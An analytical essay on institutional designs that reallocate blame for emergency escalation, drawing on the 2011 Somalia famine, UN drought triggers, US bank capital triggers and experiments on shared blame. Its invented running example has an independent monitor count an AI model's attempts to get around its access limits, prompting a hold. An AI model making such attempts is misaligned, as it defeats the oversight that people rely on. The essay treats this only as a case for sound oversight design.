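# Institutional designs that reallocate blame for emergency escalation decisions

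## How blame can delay an alarm, and what it means to reallocate it

Many institutions employ people to watch for a danger and decide when to act on it. Relief donors follow harvest forecasts, for example, and bank supervisors follow balance sheets. The step from watching to acting, such as convening decision-makers, declaring an emergency or ordering a halt, is an escalation. A false alarm is an escalation for a danger that proves absent or minor, and a missed warning is a failure to escalate before a danger that proves real. Superiors, legislators and the press can blame an official for either mistake. Officials who fear blame for a false alarm more than blame for a missed warning tend to wait, sometimes much longer than the public would want. Institutions can try to correct this by changing who takes the blame, how much they take and on what grounds.

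The 2011 famine in Somalia is a well-documented case of such waiting. On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared famine in two regions in the south. FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network then funded by the US aid agency, and a Somali counterpart under the UN's food agency had been warning of it since August 2010. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between then and the declaration. According to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), the warnings included a specific warning of famine in March 2011. Yet funding stayed essentially flat, below the level of recent years. By the day of the declaration donors had given 309 million dollars to that year's joint appeal for Somalia. A month later the total was 625 million, so donors gave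 more in that one month than in the seven before it.

The delay mattered because excess deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before relief began to move, according to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*. FEWS NET's *258,000 died due to severe food insecurity* (2013) puts the deaths at about 258,000 between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five, with a peak of about 30,000 a month from May to August 2011.

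Bailey drew on interviews with 30 donor, agency and early-warning staff and on a two-day workshop of experts to find out why early warnings so seldom lead to early action. In Bailey's account, donor officials feel strongly accountable for taxpayers' money. If an official releases funds early and the crisis never comes, the money looks wasted, although estimates for Kenya and Ethiopia suggest that donors could fund several needless early responses for what one emergency costs. Anyone can also trace the decision to the official who made it. One agency worker said of the donors, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." If the official releases funds late, nobody in particular is held responsible, since no single donor could have prevented the famine alone. Officials who prevent a famine get little credit, because they cannot easily prove that it was coming.

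Bailey found something similar inside the aid agencies. In one agency, national staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared overspending their budget and did not know the agency had funding arrangements for this situation. The agencies collectively left their appeal at its old level; one interviewee said a new appeal would have looked ridiculous when the existing one was only 35 percent funded. In *Managing Famine Risk*, Bailey (2013) describes delay as a kind of risk management. Officials who ask for more information or pass the decision on reduce the risk to themselves without reducing the risk of famine.

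It is unclear how much of the delay in Somalia officials' fear of blame explains. Interviews show what people expect to happen to a career, not how many careers suffered. Bailey also ranks donor politics above officials' caution. Under US law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached al Shabaab, the armed Islamist group that ruled the famine area, and funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, name the war as the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine. Al Shabaab had banned the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food relief agency, and some analysts think famine might have come even if the money had arrived earlier. Officials' fears hardly count when politicians want early action. Donors responded slowly to a food crisis in Ethiopia in 2000, for example, but much faster to one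 in 2003, by which time the country had become an important ally in the "war on terror".

Reallocating blame also cannot release money that donors have not given. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), from the partnership that grades food crises on a five-phase scale, reported a new risk of famine in September 2026. That month the WFP expected that from October it would have enough funds to reach fewer than 5 percent of the Somalis facing emergency hunger, according to Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026). The 2011 case is good evidence that officials had a personal reason to wait, but it gives little indication of how many weeks or months of delay that reason caused.

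### The alarm threshold

A little arithmetic makes the incentive precise. Suppose a decision-maker believes that a danger is real with probability p. A false alarm would cost this person F, and a missed warning would cost M. Correct decisions cost nothing, and an escalation made in time averts the harm. Escalating then carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it turns out to be a mistake only if the danger is absent. Waiting carries an expected cost of p × M. The decision-maker does better to escalate when

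(1 − p) × F < p × M, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

The fraction on the right is the alarm threshold, the lowest probability of danger at which this person will escalate. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed warning costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

Medical statisticians use the same rule to judge tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20 percent or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. In a clinic, that may be a matter of personal preference, since the patient lives with the result. A public official decides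 for people who bear nearly all of the harm, so a threshold far from theirs is a problem.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an official can order a 72-hour hold on one AI model, taking it out of use while specialists examine it. A needless hold harms the public by 1 unit, and a missed warning harms it by 99. The public would therefore want a hold once the chance of danger passed a threshold of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. For the official, a false alarm brings blame worth 6 units and a missed warning brings blame worth 4, because, as with the relief money, critics can trace a needless hold to the one person who signed it, while many people share the blame for a miss. The official also feels 2 percent of any harm to the public.

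| | False alarm | Missed warning | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the public | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Blame on the official | 6 | 4 | |
| 2 percent of the public cost | 0.02 | 1.98 | |
| Total cost to the official | 6.02 | 5.98 | about 50% |

The last figure is 6.02/(6.02 + 5.98). When the probability is between 1 and 50 percent, the public wants a hold and the official prefers to wait. At 10 percent, for instance, the public loses an average of 9.9 units from waiting and 0.9 from a hold, while the official loses about 0.6 from waiting and 5.4 from a hold. Anyone who faced the official's losses and looked after their own interests would wait, so the official need not be callous or lazy to do so.

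A high threshold causes delay when evidence builds up gradually. If the probability of danger were 1 percent today and doubled every week, it would pass 50 percent in the sixth week, and the official would order the hold more than five weeks after the public would have wanted it. Donors to Somalia behaved as though their threshold were close to certainty, since they gave large sums only after the UN had declared a famine.

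Equalizing the blame, which is 6 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed warning, would help surprisingly little. With blame of 5 for either mistake, the official's threshold is 5.02/(5.02 + 6.98), still about 42 percent, because the blame is equal but a missed warning does 99 times as much harm. Harsher accountability for both mistakes makes matters worse. If the blame doubles to 12 and 8, the threshold rises to about 55 percent, because the official's small share of the public's interest is now smaller relative to the blame. With no blame at all, only that share would affect the decision, and the threshold would fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 1.98), which is the public's own threshold of 1 percent.

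### Four ways to reallocate blame

An institution can move blame to another person or another time. If its members agree in advance on a trigger, a measurable condition that sets off a stated action, the people who wrote the rule answer for the action and can argue about it before anyone is under pressure. Aid agencies later tried this in Somalia, with money that can be released on the basis of a forecast. An institution can also spread blame by giving the decision to a committee, so that each member carries only part of it. It can remove blame, or at least the legal part, by granting immunity, a rule that shields a person from suit, prosecution or a duty to pay damages for certain acts. Or it can leave the official fully answerable but have critics judge how the official decided, given what people knew then, instead of how things turned out. This requires a contemporaneous record, in which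 the official notes the evidence, options and reasons when making the decision.

In the example, each one changes one or both of the official's figures (6 and 4) but neither of the public's (1 and 99). Whether the hold comes earlier depends on which of the official's figures falls and by how much.

Political scientists have mostly studied how officials try to avoid blame. Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, distinguish three strategies. In a presentational strategy, officeholders use spin, excuses or justifications to try to change what the public thinks of an event. In an agency strategy, they assign formal responsibility to someone else, typically by delegating. In a policy strategy, they choose policies or procedures that remove their own discretion or attract the least criticism. A presentational strategy can begin after a scandal breaks, but the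 other two must be in place beforehand to deflect blame. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) similarly distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance.

Under this classification, a trigger is a policy strategy. A committee or an immunity is closest to an agency strategy, because each limits one person's formal responsibility. A contemporaneous record is harder to classify because it supplies a justification, as a presentation strategy does, but the official writes it before anyone knows the outcome and so cannot tailor it to that outcome.

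Shifting formal responsibility does not always shift all of the blame. Hood and colleagues followed about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two failures in British school examinations, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. In the English case, the chair of the exams regulator left on 27 September, but the education secretary still resigned four weeks later. The findings made the researchers doubt that delegation protects ministers from criticism for operational failures, though two cases cannot settle the question.

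A strategy that protects officials may not help anyone else, and may do harm. Suppose a new rule forbids the 72-hour hold until an outside laboratory has confirmed the danger in writing. The official can now point to the rule after a missed warning, so the blame for a miss drops from 4 to 1, while the blame for a needless hold stays at 6. The official is safer from blame, but the threshold for ordering a hold has risen from about 50 to about 67 percent, even without counting the time the laboratory takes. In *The Blame Game*, a later book on the same theme, Hood describes the frustration of dealing with organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that no one is responsible for anything. A design serves the public if it brings the official's threshold closer to the public's, and an official's relief at having it is not evidence of whether it does.

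This test has the advantage of leaving motives out. A director who hands powers to an advisory board may want to deflect blame, improve the organisation, or both. In a review of *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz objects that an outsider can rarely prove which. Hood answers that the motive does not always matter, since the same act can do both. That seems right for alarms, because a minister who agrees to a trigger purely out of self-protection may still have agreed to a good one.

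Fear of blame also has benefits, which is a reason not to eliminate it entirely. It discourages officials from bending safety rules or taking bribes, as Massey notes in another review of the book. It probably also makes them read the evidence more carefully. The formula takes the probability p as given, so it does not account for the loss if an official with nothing at stake stops trying to estimate p well.

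A threshold can also end up too low. In the example, an official who ordered holds at a probability of one in a thousand would do the public more harm than good. A second food crisis suggests how this might happen. In October 2011, while Somalia was still in famine, the president of Niger appealed for help after a poor harvest in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Donors pledged money so readily that one charity worker spoke of "almost a blank cheque". FEWS NET, which had been right about Somalia, expected the Sahel to get no worse than the third of the IPC's five phases, yet the European Commission and at least two large charities raised the possibility of famine. Bailey thinks the wish to show that "lessons had been learned" did at least as much as the warnings to set off the early action. The crisis affected 18 million people, so the alarm was not simply false, but some aid workers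 felt that attention had moved away from greater need in the Horn of Africa.

Lautze and colleagues propose making one named executive in each lead relief agency accountable for acting on early warnings, with dismissal in the worst cases. Bailey raises the same worry about this proposal, that executives penalized only for delay might overreact to every warning to protect themselves. Bailey would keep the individual accountability but extend it to all the major agencies, and would reward appropriate early action as well as penalize inappropriate delay.

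## Triggers agreed in advance

Bailey proposes rewarding appropriate early action, but someone would have to decide after the event, when everyone knows the outcome, which actions were appropriate. Setting a trigger in advance lets people have that argument before any particular danger appears.

### The parts of a trigger

The official in the running example might work under this trigger, which is also invented. An independent monitor counts the AI model's attempts to get around the limits on its access. If the monitor certifies more than three attempts in a week, the official must order the 72-hour hold. The official already has the legal power to do so, and a team of specialists is on call. The official may decline only by sending written reasons to a superior within two hours.

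This trigger has six parts. The indicator is the number of attempts, and the threshold is three in a week (some AI companies have set their own thresholds for their models). The certifier is the monitor, and the default action is the hold. The means are the legal power and the specialists, which the institution has released beforehand. The last part is a rule for overriding the trigger, which means deciding not to take the action it calls for.

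Fear of blame can still influence the decision if the designers leave out any part of the arrangement. If nobody has the job of certifying the count, an official who would rather wait can dispute it. If the money or legal power is not ready, the trigger only produces a request, and whoever receives it faces the same choice the official faced before. If there is no rule for overrides, officials can override the trigger by doing nothing, and they need not explain why.

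Designers choose which of the two mistakes they would rather make when they set the threshold. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, has been writing triggers for droughts, floods and cyclones since 2019. *Anticipatory action* (2022), a review of that work by OCHA staff, recommends using past forecasts to estimate how often a proposed trigger would fire and how often it would be wrong. For Chad's drought trigger, officials check the forecast for July to September rain once a month from March to June. The trigger fires if at least a fifth of the region has at least a 42.5 percent chance of below-average rain, and OCHA expects it to fire about one year in four. Below-average rain is still less likely than not at that level, so an official acting alone would struggle to defend spending money on such odds. A second check in September fires if vegetation growth is down to 80 percent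 of the long-term average. This check is more reliable than a forecast, but it comes when the rainy season is nearly over.

Triggers also differ in how much discretion they leave the official. A self-acting trigger takes effect without further consent. A default trigger, like the one in the example, requires the action unless someone overrides it. A meeting trigger only requires people to meet or to consider acting. The World Health Organization's emergency procedure, which works through an expert committee, is close to this type. Meeting triggers are the easiest to agree on because nobody commits to much, but they do little to reduce the fear of blame, since the people at the meeting still have to decide whether to act.

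### How the blame moves

If the trigger fires, the official orders the hold and there turns out to be no danger, critics can fault the threshold, the people who chose it or the monitor's count, but they cannot say much against an official who followed the rule. The people who wrote the rule can bear this blame more easily than the official could, because there are several of them, they chose the threshold with no particular model or company in mind, and they can show that they expected a certain number of needless holds.

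An override exposes the official to far more blame. If the danger proves real, critics will have a certified warning, a rule that called for a hold, and one named person's written explanation of why there was none. The trigger shifts the burden of justification from officials who want to act to those who want to wait. Unclear evidence is not an adequate reason for waiting, because the people who set the threshold knew the evidence would be unclear.

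If blame for a false alarm falls from 6 units to 1 once the trigger has fired, and blame for a miss after an override rises from 4 to 10, the alarm threshold is 1.02/(1.02 + 11.98), or about 8 percent. As before, this includes the official's small share of the public's harm.

| Official's total cost | False alarm | Missed warning | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 6.02 | 5.98 | about 50% |
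| Trigger has fired | 1.02 | 11.98 | about 8% |
| Trigger exists but has not fired | 6.02 | 3.98 | about 60% |

If the probability again doubles weekly from 1 percent, the official now orders the hold around the end of the third week instead of in the sixth, provided the trigger has fired by then. If the indicator is so slow that the trigger fires only when the probability reaches 40 percent, the hold comes about two days sooner than it would without a trigger.

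The official's threshold of 8 percent is still eight times the public's 1 percent. If the trigger fires when the probability is 5 percent, the public wants a hold, but the official would rather write the override. To lower the official's threshold to 1 percent, blame for a needless hold would have to fall to about 0.1. With an automatic trigger, the official's threshold no longer matters, but nobody can stop the hold if the monitor's counter is broken.

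The last row of the table shows a drawback of having a trigger. Before the trigger fires, an official who misses a danger can say that the count never reached the agreed level. If this excuse cuts the blame for a miss from 4 to 2, the official's threshold for escalating rises to about 60 percent. A trigger can therefore make officials less willing to escalate before it fires and more willing afterward, so its overall effect depends heavily on how early it fires.

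All of this assumes that critics excuse people for following a rule, but they may not. In the English examinations case, the education secretary resigned even though a regulator held formal responsibility.

### The UN's drought trigger in Somalia

OCHA wrote its first trigger for Somalia, where donors had waited so long in 2011. Planning began in early 2019, and a draft was ready by September (Gettliffe, 2021, *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*). The money was to come from the Central Emergency Response Fund, a standing UN relief fund.

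OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* defines the trigger using the IPC scale, on which phase 3 is a crisis and phase 4 an emergency. The trigger fires if forecasters project that more than 20 percent of the population will be in phase 3 or worse, and also expect either that share to rise by a further 5 percent or more than 2.5 percent of the population to be in phase 4 or worse. Somalia has many hungry people even in an ordinary year, so a high number alone does not show that an exceptional crisis is coming. The trigger would not fire if 30 percent were projected to be in phase 3 or worse, with no rise expected and 2 percent in phase 4 or worse, but it would fire if those shares were 21 percent and 3 percent. The wording leaves open whether "a further 5%" means five percentage points or one-twentieth more people, which could decide a close case.

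FEWS NET and its Somali counterpart supply the projections every quarter. When the trigger is met, UN agencies and their partners carry out measures from an agreed list, such as giving cash to poor households, treating livestock and repairing water supplies.

In 2019 the projections fell just short of the threshold. In mid-2020 they crossed it, with 22 percent of Somalis expected to be in phase 3 or worse between July and September. The causes were locusts, floods and the COVID-19 pandemic, not drought. The designers had tied a drought plan to an indicator of hunger, which can rise for many reasons. Nobody had settled what to do if something other than drought pushed the indicator past the threshold, so officials had to decide whether money meant for drought could be used for these other crises.

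OCHA released 15 million dollars for Somalia in June, and Gettliffe records its five reasons. First, the projection had crossed the threshold. Second, acting was the default, since the trigger was meant to reduce uncertainty about when to act. Third, early action could limit how much the locusts, floods and pandemic compounded one another. Fourth, it would signal to other contingency funds that they should move early. Fifth, it would teach OCHA how such plans work in practice. The first two reasons are what one would expect from people who can point to a rule. The last two have less to do with hunger in Somalia, and an office that wanted to show its pilot worked had its own motive for releasing the money.

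The release compares well with 2011 in one respect, because the money moved before the months when forecasters expected hunger rather than after a declaration of famine. Gettliffe found that the fund paid out much faster after receiving proposals than it had been able to before. Spending the money went less smoothly, and the agencies' limited capacity seemed to delay the work more than funding did. They had planned for a slow-moving drought and had to adapt those plans to three threats that differed in timing and place. It is unclear how far the work prevented harm rather than relieved harm that had already happened. The agencies welcomed the funds, but some asked why they had spent months designing a plan for drought. Gettliffe recommends a trigger specific to the hazard, outside review of the trigger, and clear procedures for monitoring it and for what happens once it is met.

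Gettliffe drew on 24 interviews and observation of meetings, which suits questions about process but cannot show how many people the early money helped. The best evidence on that comes from an evaluation in Bangladesh, described in *Anticipatory action*. Households that received cash before an extreme flood were eating better three months later than households that received none, and the effect was largest for those who got the money earliest. This supports acting early, regardless of what prompts the action. In February 2021 the Somali trigger fired again, this time for an approaching drought, and OCHA put the plan into effect.

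The sums were small. Even before the famine declaration in 2011, donors had given that year's appeal twenty times what the trigger released. Between July 2020 and June 2022, the UN fund spent just over 60 million dollars on its trigger pilots in three countries, less than 6 percent of its spending. OCHA also prefers "no regrets" measures, which do some good even if the shock never comes. Small sums and no-regrets measures both limit the waste from a false alarm, and that probably did as much as the rule itself to make officials willing to act.

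### Capital triggers for American banks

Bank supervision is a longer and harder test of triggers agreed in advance. More than 2,900 federally insured American banks and thrifts (savings institutions) failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Regulators had let many weak ones stay open in the hope that they would recover, a practice called forbearance. Their incentives resembled those of the relief donors. A supervisor who closes a bank has to answer for it immediately, while the cost of leaving it open may come years later and falls on the insurance fund that protects depositors. In 1991 Congress responded with Prompt Corrective Action, a set of triggers that require regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts.

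The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly examined these triggers. The table lists the main thresholds as of 2011. A bank falls into a lower category if it fails any one of the ratios.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Almost no restrictions |
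| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by requiring a sale of shares or a merger |
| Critically undercapitalized | | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

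Some restrictions on an undercapitalized bank take effect automatically, while closure is a default that officials can override. Under the rule described in GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007), the bank's regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, must both agree to an override and document why another course would cost the fund less in the long run. After 90 days the override lapses, and they must make a new determination or close the bank. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that state, the regulator must close it unless, among other conditions, the regulator and the head of the FDIC both certify that it is viable. An official who wants to delay closure therefore has to share the decision with a second agency and justify it again in writing after three months.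 If the bank then fails at a large loss, an inspector general has to investigate why.

Some room for judgment is useful. GAO sampled 24 banks that fell below the thresholds from 2001 to 2005. Regulators left six of them alone. One had missed a ratio by a hundredth of a percent for a single quarter. Another had sold so many new shares that the incoming money pushed its ratio below the threshold. Of the other 18, 15 raised capital, merged or closed without any loss to the fund. But the economy was strong, and buyers for weak banks were easy to find.

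The 2008 financial crisis tested Prompt Corrective Action more severely. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for banks that had gone through Prompt Corrective Action and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

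This comparison is weaker evidence against triggers than it looks. All the banks were subject to the same law, and the 25 that bypassed the thresholds tended to be larger and may have held more capital, so they do not show what would have happened without the law. FDIC officials say many banks keep extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, but those banks appear in the comparison only if they failed. Still, Congress had meant to prevent losses to the fund in the great majority of failures, and the triggers did not achieve this in the crisis.

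GAO's main explanation is that capital is a late indicator. When a borrower stops paying, the bank's capital does not fall until the bank records the loss. Of the banks in the process that failed, nearly half had spent two quarters or less in the undercapitalized range. Bad loans, poor earnings, a shortage of assets that the bank could sell quickly and heavy lending to one sector all gave one to two years' warning. A one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. GAO combined such measures in a model and applied it to data from early 2008. The model estimated an average chance of failure of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without tripping a capital trigger, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

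Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. The law allowed regulators to act on problems they saw before a bank's capital fell, but they used that discretion unevenly. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28 percent had faced none until the last 90. After June 2009, those shares fell to about 22 and 8 percent.

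The record does not establish that supervisors used an untripped trigger as an excuse not to act, as in the last row of the earlier table. GAO had found the same reluctance in 1991, before the triggers existed, so the triggers did not create it, but it persisted after they were introduced. The Federal Reserve, one of the regulators, denied that its enforcement had been inconsistent, and the FDIC objected that the crisis years dominated the results. GAO answered that periods of distress are when the triggers matter, which seems right.

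One finding suggests that a trigger can move blame. Regulators told GAO that Prompt Corrective Action helped state supervisors close failing banks, because supervisors often faced heavy pressure to give those banks more time and a supervisor who can cite a legal duty is in a stronger position than one who is exercising judgment. This is the regulators' own account, and nobody seems to have measured how much criticism supervisors avoided.

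### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed within days of each other in March 2023, although their capital ratios had not indicated trouble. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, better than the average for its size. Signature Bank's was 10 percent, above what regulators required. Between 2019 and 2021, total assets grew by 198 percent at Silicon Valley Bank and 134 percent at Signature Bank. Both relied on deposits too large for insurance to cover, which customers tend to withdraw quickly when they suspect trouble. GAO initially put the cost to the insurance fund at about 22.5 billion dollars. Its follow-up report, *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), gives an estimated net loss of 3.2 billion.

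Examiners had been writing to Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank about their weaknesses since 2018. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how Silicon Valley Bank tested whether it could meet a rush of withdrawals. Federal Reserve officials said the bank had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its group. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank collapsed eight months later. At Signature Bank, recommendations from 2018 were still open in 2023, and the FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

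The Federal Reserve gave examiners ten factors to weigh before escalating, including the number of open concerns, but set no threshold for that number. Its officials defended this as leaving examiners room to fit their response to each bank and to new kinds of risk. GAO thought the vagueness could have contributed to the delay, and cited a Bank for International Settlements report that recommends a minimum set of rules, with discretion in addition. Most of the examiners interviewed had found the procedures clear and easy to apply but had not escalated in time, so confusion about the procedures probably did not cause the delay.

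Discretion also lets managers override an examiner without leaving much trace. Examiners at two banks told GAO they were concerned that FDIC managers changed conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome disagreement.

In August 2023 the FDIC introduced a meeting trigger. If a serious concern was still open at the end of an examination cycle, examiners had to consider enforcement, and anyone who decided against it had to justify the decision in writing. Had that rule been in place, Signature Bank's examiners would have had to consider enforcement as early as 2019, though GAO could not tell whether they would have taken it. The FDIC said it planned to make escalation the expected course, which would bring the meeting trigger closer to a default.

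GAO also asked Congress to require triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. In 2011 it had recommended that the regulators consider such triggers, and they formed a working group but decided not to propose any. According to GAO, Congress had not acted as of February 2026. The Federal Reserve was still reviewing its escalation procedures in August 2026.

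### Three premises behind the case for triggers

The case for triggers depends on three premises. Some indicator must change early enough for action to help. People with a stake in the result must not be able to distort the indicator easily. When the indicator crosses the threshold, the rule must be in force and officials must still be willing to follow it. If all three hold, and blame shifts as in the example, a trigger will lead officials to act earlier.

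GAO's model shows that early indicators of bank failure exist, but they produce many false alarms. If the model's estimate of a 20 percent chance of failure within a year is sound, about four in five banks with that score would survive the year. Intervening in all of them makes sense only if the intervention does little harm to healthy banks. Forecasters face a similar trade-off, because forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they extend. For some hazards, there are no tested forecasts on which to base a trigger. OCHA decided against a formal flood trigger in South Sudan for this reason, although it used the data it had to start some work before the rains.

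A good indicator for the last crisis may also be a poor one for the next. FDIC officials made this objection to GAO's proposal, and regulators who tried in the 1990s to add lending concentration to the capital rules never found a reliable measure. GAO's own 2011 model lends the objection some support. It treated large holdings of securities as a sign of safety because a bank can sell them to meet withdrawals, but Silicon Valley Bank's long-term securities lost value as interest rates rose, and those losses helped cause its failure. Using several indicators reduces this risk but does not remove it, which is a reason to keep some discretion to act before any trigger is met.

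The premise about manipulation is weak in banking, because banks report their own capital. Inaccurate records concealed the condition of the First National Bank of Keystone, which failed in 1999. Southern Pacific Bank overstated its capital, never reached the critical category on paper, and cost the insurance fund $93 million. Inspectors general reviewed 50 banks that failed between 2007 and mid-2009. Of these, 42 had set aside too little for bad loans, which made their capital look stronger than it was.

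A trigger can fail because of whoever certifies that its conditions are met. Examiners knew of trouble at Superior Bank in 1993, eight years before it failed. GAO and the Treasury's inspector general suggest that the triggers would have applied sooner if the regulator had acknowledged the trouble then. A regulator who avoids looking closely at a number in effect overrides the trigger, without the second agency, written reasons or 90-day limit that a formal override requires. Somalia's arrangement is better because the people who might want to delay relief do not produce the projections. The separation is still incomplete, since UN agencies spend the money and one of the forecasting bodies belongs to a UN agency. Any resulting bias would be toward releasing relief too soon.

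The written capital thresholds withstood pressure and did not change between 1992 and 2011, but attempts to add earlier triggers fared much worse. The 1991 law had also required numerical standards for banks' loan quality and earnings, which might have prompted action before capital fell. Banks complained of the burden, and in 1994 Congress dropped the requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead. After the 2008 crisis, another law told the Federal Reserve to set early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies using forward-looking measures, but the rule it proposed in 2012 was never finished. Earlier triggers are likely to fare worse because they catch more banks that would have been fine. Each of those banks has grounds to complain, while the depositors and taxpayers who benefit do not know that they do.

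The most recent change also runs against GAO's advice. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule that limits what they may treat as an "unsafe or unsound practice". Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice qualifies only if it has materially harmed a bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The rule's standard for examiners' formal warnings also focuses on material financial risk. Supporters argued that too many warnings concerned paperwork and took up bank employees' time. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies responded that this had not been demonstrated and was contrary to their experience. Like GAO, they cited Silicon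 Valley Bank, but they concluded from it that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks.

The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, and the Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Examiners can still comment informally on poor planning. But to issue a formal warning about it, they must now argue that it could lead to material financial harm, and they will have a harder time defending the warning if no such harm occurs.

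## Collective decision bodies

Bank examiners have less reason to avoid writing a formal warning when a committee shares responsibility for it than when they must defend it alone.

How a committee spreads blame depends on its powers. When a committee makes the decision itself, its members share responsibility for the result. If a panel of five votes on a 72-hour hold, for example, all five answer for a needless hold or a missed warning. An advisory body only makes recommendations to an official, who decides alone but can cite the advice afterwards. In a chain of approvals, each person must sign in turn before a proposal goes ahead, so anyone can block an escalation but nobody is responsible for starting one.

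### What experiments show about sharing blame

People are more likely to share a decision after a bad result. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, ran an online gambling game with 125 people and then repeated it with 496. In each of 48 rounds, players first chose whether to play alone or to add their vote to a group of five, which followed the majority. They then picked one of two lotteries and saw what both had paid. The worse the result of playing alone, the more likely players were to join the group in the next round. They were also more likely to leave the group after a bad result, so part of the pattern is that people change something when they lose. About half the players (60 of the 125 and 269 of the 496) hardly ever switched between playing alone and joining the group.

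Joining a group also changed how people chose. Both the prospect of regret and the expected value of the lotteries influenced them less. A designer who wants bolder officials would welcome the first effect, but the second means that players paid less attention to which lottery was better. El Zein and Bahrami suggest that some players may have joined to save effort. Officials who trust four colleagues to read the evidence might do the same.

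*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) describes a related experiment that recorded the brain activity of 40 people as they gambled alone, in pairs or in groups of five. The players reported feeling less responsible when they decided with others. Both experiments measured how players felt about their own choices. Nobody else had any reason to blame them, and the stakes were a bonus of a few pounds at most.

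*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by how much other people punished a decision-maker. Player A could split 20 points equally among four players or choose an unfair split that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 point each. A could also let B choose. Afterwards, one of the two disadvantaged players could give up a point to take up to 7 points from the rest. When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Delegating shifted punishment from A to B without reducing the total, since A and B together lost 5.02 points when A chose the unfair split and 5.27 when B did.

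Players understood that delegating would protect them from punishment. Only 17 percent delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56 percent did when somebody could. In another version, A could leave the choice to a die. This protected A much less than delegating to a person, so it evidently helps to have another person to blame. A lost 2.98 points after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 after choosing the unfair split directly.

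Committee members who vote the same way may not be blamed equally. A vote is pivotal if the group's decision would have been different without it. When members vote one after another, researchers usually treat the vote that completes the majority as pivotal. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), 144 people played a similar game in which three voters chose in turn between a fair and an unfair split. When the unfair split won, the pivotal voter lost 2.12 points on average. Others who had voted for it while the result was still open lost 1.72, those who did so after it was settled lost 0.86, and those who had voted against it lost 0.15. Of 43 voters who consistently chose the unfair split when they voted third and their vote decided the outcome, 9 voted against it when they voted second and could have secured its majority.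 They seem to have hoped that the third voter would vote for it instead.

The finding that pivotal voters receive extra blame is fragile. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* could not replicate it, and found that punishment depended on how unkind a vote was. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, added a step to the game in which one voter chose two of three possible splits to put to the vote. With 60 players over 30 rounds, completing the majority had no significant effect on punishment, but making the proposal sometimes did. Players who proposed the two least fair splits and voted for the fairer one lost 1.29 points, compared with 0.31 for others who voted the same way. Players who proposed fairer pairs drew no extra punishment.

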